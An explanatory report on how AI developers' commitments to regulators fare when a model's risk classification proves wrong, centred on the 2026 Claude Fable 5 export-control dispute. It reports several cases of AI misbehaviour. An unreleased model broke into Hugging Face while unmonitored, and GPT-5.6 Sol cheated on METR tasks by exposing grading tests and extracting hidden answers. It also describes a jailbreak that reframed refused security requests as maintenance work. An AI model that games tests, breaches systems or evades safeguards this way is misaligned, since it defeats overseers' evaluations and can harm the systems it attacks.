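# Commitments between AI developers and regulators when the risk classification was wrong

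## Agreements, evaluations and risk classifications

AI developers make promises to governments about their most capable models, such as to test a model before release, to keep a filter running, or to let government staff examine the system. Any such promise to a public authority is a *commitment*, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Most commitments rest on a technical judgement about how dangerous the model is. That judgement can be wrong, and the model may prove more dangerous, or much less dangerous, than both parties believed when they made the agreement. What happens to the commitment then depends partly on the law and partly on what the parties owe each other. This question arose in practice in June 2026, in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

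### From a test to a promise

In an invented case, a company tests a new model on forty practice computer networks, and the model breaks into twenty-six of them without human help. This is an *evaluation*, a test or study meant to show what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. From the result, the staff conclude that the model can break into an ordinary company's network with nobody guiding it. This factual claim is the *technical premise*. The company's rules also set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which extra duties apply. The staff decide that the model is above it, and that decision is the *risk classification*. The company then offers to release the model with a filter that refuses requests for help with attacks, and to keep the filter on, if the authority agrees not to block the release. The filter is a *safeguard*, and the promise to keep it running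 is the commitment.

Any step in this reasoning can be wrong even if the others are right. The score may be correct, but if nobody was defending the practice networks, the premise about ordinary companies may still be false. Or the premise may be true, but the company's threshold concerns well-defended targets, so the staff have put the model in the wrong category. Or the classification may be right, but the filter is a poor response because it mostly stops security staff from testing their own systems. The agreement also assumes that the filter works, which needs a separate evaluation. Someone who says "the classification was wrong" could mean any of these problems, and the remedy depends on which one occurred.

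### Who does the classifying

In the example, the developer classified its own model against thresholds it had written. The law can also classify a model by presumption. The EU, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Alternatively, an authority can designate a particular model, as with the American label "covered frontier model".

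A presumption based on computation needs no test of what the model can do, so it is quick to apply but only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI keeps compute thresholds and capability testing in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

A company's safety framework is not strictly a commitment to anyone outside the company, but it becomes close to one when the company cites it to governments, as OpenAI (2025) did in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting such frameworks, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

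### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal. The model in the invented case is probably High, though an opponent of that classification would first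 dispute what counts as "reasonably hardened".

OpenAI uses judgment as well as test scores to classify a model's risk. Its staff run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and may add slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies by outsiders. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which also considers how good the tests were. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

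The testers try to imitate a capable attacker by using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best tools available at the time. OpenAI still treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to elicit its abilities. Testers can therefore confirm that the model has an ability by eliciting it, but failing to elicit it with the tools they have doesn't rule it out.

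*Precautionary classification* means treating a model as above a threshold because the evidence cannot rule it out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was applying its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and monitoring every use of the model with tools, and it had kept a significant number of workloads on pause. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. In this case, the later evidence agreed with the precautionary classification. Had the new tests come out the other way, OpenAI would have lost weeks to delay and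 then faced the awkward task of relaxing safeguards it had just announced.

In its summary of the 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that the two thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one must also have them during development. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Some Astra training met the new security rules in August and seems to have continued. Whether that was consistent with the halt requirement depends on whether the new rules amount to the Critical standard, and OpenAI both writes that standard and judges whether it has met it. In 2025, the company expected to update the Framework before any model got this far, but it was still announcing the update on 18 August 2026.

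### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, as a "voluntary framework". It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

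None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's table covers cyberattacks. Hacking would therefore not put the model in the invented case, or Astra, over any of them, though Anthropic might still choose to respond in other ways. So saying that a model is "above the threshold" means little without specifying whose threshold.

Beside each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It also relies less on pass marks than on written argument, which it publishes in a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) into numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This helps when something goes wrong,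 because a critic can point to the claim that failed. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough.

Under both frameworks, safeguards can weaken even when the classification is correct, because both consider *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with poor protection, OpenAI may lower its safeguards, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. When that comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. An authority that treated either framework as a fixed promise would have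 overlooked these exceptions.

### What it means for a commitment to hold

People who ask whether a commitment "holds" after its premise turns out to be false may be asking whether anyone can enforce it, whether the developer is keeping it, or whether the developer ought to keep it. The answers to these three questions often differ.

A commitment is enforceable if a court or regulator can compel a developer to keep it or punish the developer for breaking it. OpenAI's two documents describe some of the same practices, but the company uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator may be able to enforce the legally required practices in a document but not the others.

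Developers sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. Anthropic publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, though this is its assessment of its own work.

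Partly kept commitments are harder to assess. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors. He judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, but thought it plausible that they satisfied the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

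People disagree most about whether a promise *ought* to be kept, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows why. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. GovAI's analysts concluded that, on balance, it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

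One can accept both positions, because GovAI's point is about what a company should promise from now on, and Mowshowitz's is about people who have already acted on the old promise. Anthropic could have been right to change the policy and still have owed something to those who had trusted it. A regulator may have relied on a promise even more heavily, because it may have given something up in exchange, such as a longer review before release. Anthropic justified its change by its view of competitors, and a developer that discovers its model was never dangerous has a better excuse than that for changing a commitment.

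### Commitments worth having anyway

If the company in the invented case learns that it was wrong and the model cannot break into ordinary networks, its promise to run the filter loses most of its purpose, and the filter blocks legitimate users for very little benefit. A promise to let government testers examine each new model before release would still have been worth making, whatever the tests showed, and the testers might have caught the mistake.

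Anthropic has agreements of this kind with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave their staff early versions of its filters, internal documentation, and models with and without protection. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and one discovery led Anthropic to redesign the filter system instead of patching the single fault. The value of this work depends partly on the risk classification, since work on a filter matters less if the model never needed one, but access to the unprotected model is useful either way.

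A developer can also deliberately commit to a duty regardless of how a model is classified. Anthropic's earlier rules required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic still published a sabotage risk report for the model because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the report no longer depended on getting the threshold determination right.

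After misjudging one of its models, OpenAI also made its monitoring depend less on estimates of individual models. In July 2026 the unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. In August OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations with tools on all models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model. By November it was monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026).

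The drawback of a broad duty is that it also applies to harmless models. OpenAI put the overhead of its August monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. Nobody would want to apply every safeguard to all models with that much overhead, so many commitments will still depend on premises that might be false.

### Stability and accuracy

Developers want commitments to remain stable because compliance is expensive and slow. OpenAI reports that rebuilding its research environments after the Hugging Face breach was very costly and delayed its research. A company that has paid to meet a requirement does not want it to change the next quarter, or to be the only company that paid. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI made the competitive argument openly in a proposal for common capability thresholds, saying that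 shared standards would keep developers who put safety first from falling behind those who do not.

A regulator hires testers and writes guidance based on what a developer has promised, and it tells the public that someone is dealing with the risk. If the promise lapses whenever the developer reruns a test and gets a more favorable result, the public has little reason to believe the regulator's next announcement.

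But neither side benefits from keeping a wrong classification in place. If a model is placed in a higher risk category than the facts warrant (*over-classification*), the developer loses sales and computing power, and people who defend networks may not get useful tools. If the category is too low (*under-classification*), the authority vouches for protection that is too weak, and the developer may discover the error through an incident, as OpenAI did in July.

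The thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In April it clarified its definition of automated AI research, because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both changes were probably improvements, but an agreement that referred only to "Anthropic's thresholds" in February would have meant something different by summer, even if neither party had renegotiated it.

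Anthropic's rule for its Roadmap goals lets the company change a goal as its understanding improves, but commits it to trying not to make a goal less ambitious merely because the company failed to reach it. The distinction between learning something and falling short is sensible, but outsiders will struggle to tell which one led to a change, since a developer that has fallen short can usually cite something it has learned.

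## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a government order led the company to switch it off. The government believed that a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards gave attackers dangerous help they could not easily find elsewhere. Anthropic disagreed, and the two sides never publicly settled the question. The government lifted its controls on 30 June after Anthropic made several commitments, one of which is hard to justify unless the government was right.

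### Release and shutdown

Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

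Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round part of these safeguards. They took a security request that Fable 5 had refused and presented it as ordinary maintenance work. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon notified Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon also shared a report on the bypass with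 the administration that evening. It isn't clear who started this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and a person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an unprecedented use of export controls on AI models. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real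 time, so by ten that evening it had turned off both models for everyone.

### What the government believed

The government has never published its technical case, and accounts of Lutnick's letter differ in emphasis. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be accurate, because he could have named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received no specific details, and only verbal evidence of a bypass.

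Officials explained some of their reasoning through the press. In their calls with Anthropic, they maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that they reportedly reasoned that if Amazon's researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. An administration official told Axios that rival models had escaped the same treatment because none of them exceeded the level Mythos had reached. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused.

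Two other concerns had little to do with what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. The National Security Agency had also been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Some reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied having any such links. If the growing list was the government's real reason for acting, testing the bypass could not have resolved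 its concern.

Amazon has said very little publicly. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks and that it does not share the details. So the people who found the bypass have not said publicly how dangerous they thought it was, and everything known about their report comes from others who read it.

### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic based its reply on marginal risk. Its staff gave the tasks from the Amazon report to other models that were already available, most of them weaker. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company tried on the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had allowed only routine defensive work, which the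 classifiers had been blocking out of caution.

If these results are right, this bypass gave an attacker almost nothing, but the results are weaker evidence about the next one. Anthropic itself considers Fable 5 too dangerous for general release without its classifiers, and a government could reasonably treat a small flaw in them as a warning about the whole safeguard. Anthropic responded by distinguishing bypasses by severity. A minor bypass reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks an entire class of them. The company said that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing by its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms, but that somebody probably would eventually.

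Anthropic could have been right about the Amazon finding, and the government could also have been right that the safeguards would eventually fail. Anthropic objected that the same is true of every developer's safeguards. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release one.

### Who has checked

The closest thing to an independent reading of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

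By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on it. They needed several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into scripts for testing the repairs. She thought the model had behaved as it should, and that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing software.

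Moussouris's "scripts that test the patches" are probably what Anthropic called an exploit demonstration, because a common way to test a patch is to try to exploit the vulnerability it fixes. This is why the two sides could interpret the same output differently. Moussouris also came to the report with a settled view. She had spent years renegotiating an international export-control agreement whose broad wording had covered legitimate security work, and she saw the same mistake here.

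More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported findings. But according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the report when they signed. The letter is useful evidence of what experienced practitioners thought of these models in general, but weak evidence about Amazon's experiment.

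The comparison tests therefore rest on Anthropic's word. Moussouris wrote in July that other frontier models would find the same bugs, but she did not describe running those models. Anthropic also says that its later fix stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it is the source for the most favourable official opinion in the dispute. It says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

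No official body has publicly admitted an error. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments and said that a letter of this kind did not require review by other departments.

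Kessler's testimony is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think so, either it formed that view after 12 June or the order rested on something other than the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic may also have made CAISI's opinion sound more favourable than it was. A published CAISI evaluation would resolve most of these questions.

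### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday 16 June. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, allowing Mythos 5 to go to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. His letter left Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved institutions at any time.

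Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. His public explanations were brief. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to an evaluation of the diversion risks (the risks of the models reaching hostile users) "now presented" by the two models. The word "now" allows the government to maintain that the models were safe enough on 30 June but had not been on 12 June.

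The 30 June letter lists three things Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026): detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, quotes the letter's final paragraph, in which the department reserves the right to reconsider "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. It also notes that the letter does not define what would justify new controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the three commitments remain undisclosed.

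The reservation is also one-sided. It lets the government tighten the terms if things turn out worse than it believed, but in the published accounts Anthropic has no matching right to ask for release if things turn out better.

### Which undertakings needed the premise

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced a new classifier and a longer list of undertakings, which it presented as partly a continuation of nearly two years of work with the government. The table shows whether each one would still have a purpose if the Amazon bypass had given attackers nothing new.

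| Undertaking | Where it appears | Does it depend on the disputed premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | Lutnick's letter | No. Any capable model needs this. |
| Work on protocols and standards for present and future releases | Lutnick's letter | No. |
| Report malicious activity | Lutnick's letter | No. |
| Block the technique in Amazon's report with a new classifier | Anthropic's announcement | Yes, almost entirely. |
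| Give government partners early access to models and their safeguards | Anthropic's announcement | No. Early testing could show whether such a premise is true. |
| Investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the fixes | Anthropic's announcement | In part. The parties must agree on what is "significant". |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | No. |
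| Work towards a common industry standard | Anthropic's announcement | No, though the dispute made the need obvious. |

Most of the package, then, would still make sense if the government were found to have been wrong. The classifier is the exception, and it is odd given Anthropic's own account of the facts. Anthropic trained it to block behaviour the company had just described as routine defensive work, and admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request too, the user still gets the work done.

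The classifier was still useful to Anthropic, since it was part of how the company got its product back, but its drawbacks fell mostly on users. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the fix had the effect she had warned about. She wrote that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos.

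### The classifier after July

Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards twice before the end of the year, each time with a new model release. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before. It attributed part of the drop to a rule change that let customers use the model to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them.

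Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was discover vulnerabilities. Within two months of promising to block that behaviour, Anthropic was letting ordinary customers do much of the same on a more capable model. It still prohibited exploit demonstration, the part of the report that most resembles an attack.

In the technical documentation for its new model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had still kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyber work, and that the classifiers would trigger more often than those on its Opus 5 model. They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had "at launch". If that means the June launch, the safeguards had become less intrusive than they were before the dispute began.

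Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, it produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It still blocked penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, again based on its own assessment.

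Anthropic may have had reasons for this other than believing the July classifier was a mistake. It had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time, as Axios noted in September in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It also had a commercial reason. The founder of one company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

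Anthropic changed its biology safeguards in a similar way, without a comparable dispute. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reported that in August the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to another model by about 85%. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, then retrained and tested it. Anthropic's assessments had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to a malicious actor in biology, and the company did not withdraw that finding. A developer can evidently make a safeguard more precise while still believing in the danger it guards against, so the cyber changes do not prove that anyone had changed their mind about June.

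As of December, there was no public sign that the Commerce Department had approved the loosening, objected to it, or reconsidered whether its first evaluation was correct. Its late-June evaluation assessed the risk after two weeks of changes and negotiation. Officials may have said nothing about the September and November releases because they had come to accept Anthropic's view of vulnerability-finding, had agreed to the changes in private, or had more urgent things to do.

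### The other undertakings

The UK AI Security Institute and two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release. This is evidence that pre-release testing continued in general, but it does not show whether Anthropic kept its June promise to expand access for designated US government partners, because the details of what they received are not public. Anthropic did develop an access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology abilities in partnership with the US government, so the two were cooperating on at least one later release.

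Anthropic had said it would join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities as part of its promise to share information. The White House had launched one by mid-July, as Moussouris noted on her company's blog. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic has promptly reported jailbreaks and malicious activity, because such reports are normally confidential. The joint research is also hard to check, because Anthropic promised a "significant" allocation of computing power without giving a figure.

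More is known about the work on a common standard. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise if it seems to understate the danger but may not lower.

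If the jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools do, the scoring stops there and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw.

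By this method, and on Anthropic's test results, the bypass that took Fable 5 off the market would presumably rate CJS-0. The government might well have rejected that rating in June, since the two sides disputed the comparison with existing tools. With a shared scale, both would at least have had to say which tools they were comparing against, and it helps that Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is one of the partners working on the scale. In late November Anthropic was still calling it an early draft, and a CJS-0 rating would not oblige a government to leave a model on sale.

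## Ways a risk classification can be wrong

In public, Anthropic and the US government disagreed mainly about whether the Amazon bypass gave attackers anything that other models did not. But a classification can also be wrong because a test was faulty, because the testers measured a poor stand-in for danger, because a sound result went out of date, or because one party supplied bad information. The strength of a party's case for undoing an agreement depends heavily on the kind of error. A party that signed because of a miscalculation has a good case for starting again. If the result was sound but went out of date, the party has a case only for changing the terms from then on. A party that supplied the bad information has hardly any case.

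### Faulty measurements

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a clear example in its own work. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. In March, METR (2026) explained that its software had wrongly penalised large values of β. This made every curve too flat, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task time. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

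This was a mistake, but it would rarely be enough to undo an agreement, because METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in either direction. Defensible choices also changed the results more than the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. METR then altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. If an authority wrote a ten-hour threshold into an agreement, whether a model crossed it would depend on METR's statistical choices as well as the model's performance.

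In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

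| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Under the standard rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

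All of these figures are calculated correctly. The standard rule suits someone who wants to know how much work a model can do without cheating. Someone worried about cyberattacks could reasonably count a model's breaking into its own test as relevant evidence. The scoring rule is therefore part of the technical premise, and two parties who agree on a time horizon but not on the rule may not have agreed to the same thing.

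METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond competing models. METR had earlier judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement even though its horizon could have been from 75 to 350 minutes. A classification can still hold when one measurement is unreliable, if other evidence supported it. A party that wants to get out of an agreement because a measurement was wrong therefore has to show that the classification depended on that measurement.

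### Poor proxies

Danger is hard to measure, so developers and regulators usually measure something easier that they expect to correlate with it. The EU's presumption uses training computation. The classification can be wrong even when a developer reports that figure exactly, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. A model just below the threshold may be more capable than an older one well above it.

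Time horizons also rely on a proxy, because METR uses the time a task takes humans to represent how hard it is for a model. These times are often estimated, and METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to its later analysis, about one in five estimates is off by more than a factor of four.

In biology, developers rely heavily on written tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that every model it compared beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. Such tests do not measure whether a model would help a beginner in the laboratory, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading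 AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

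The trial is too weak to show that developers had over-classified their models in biology. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. And the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

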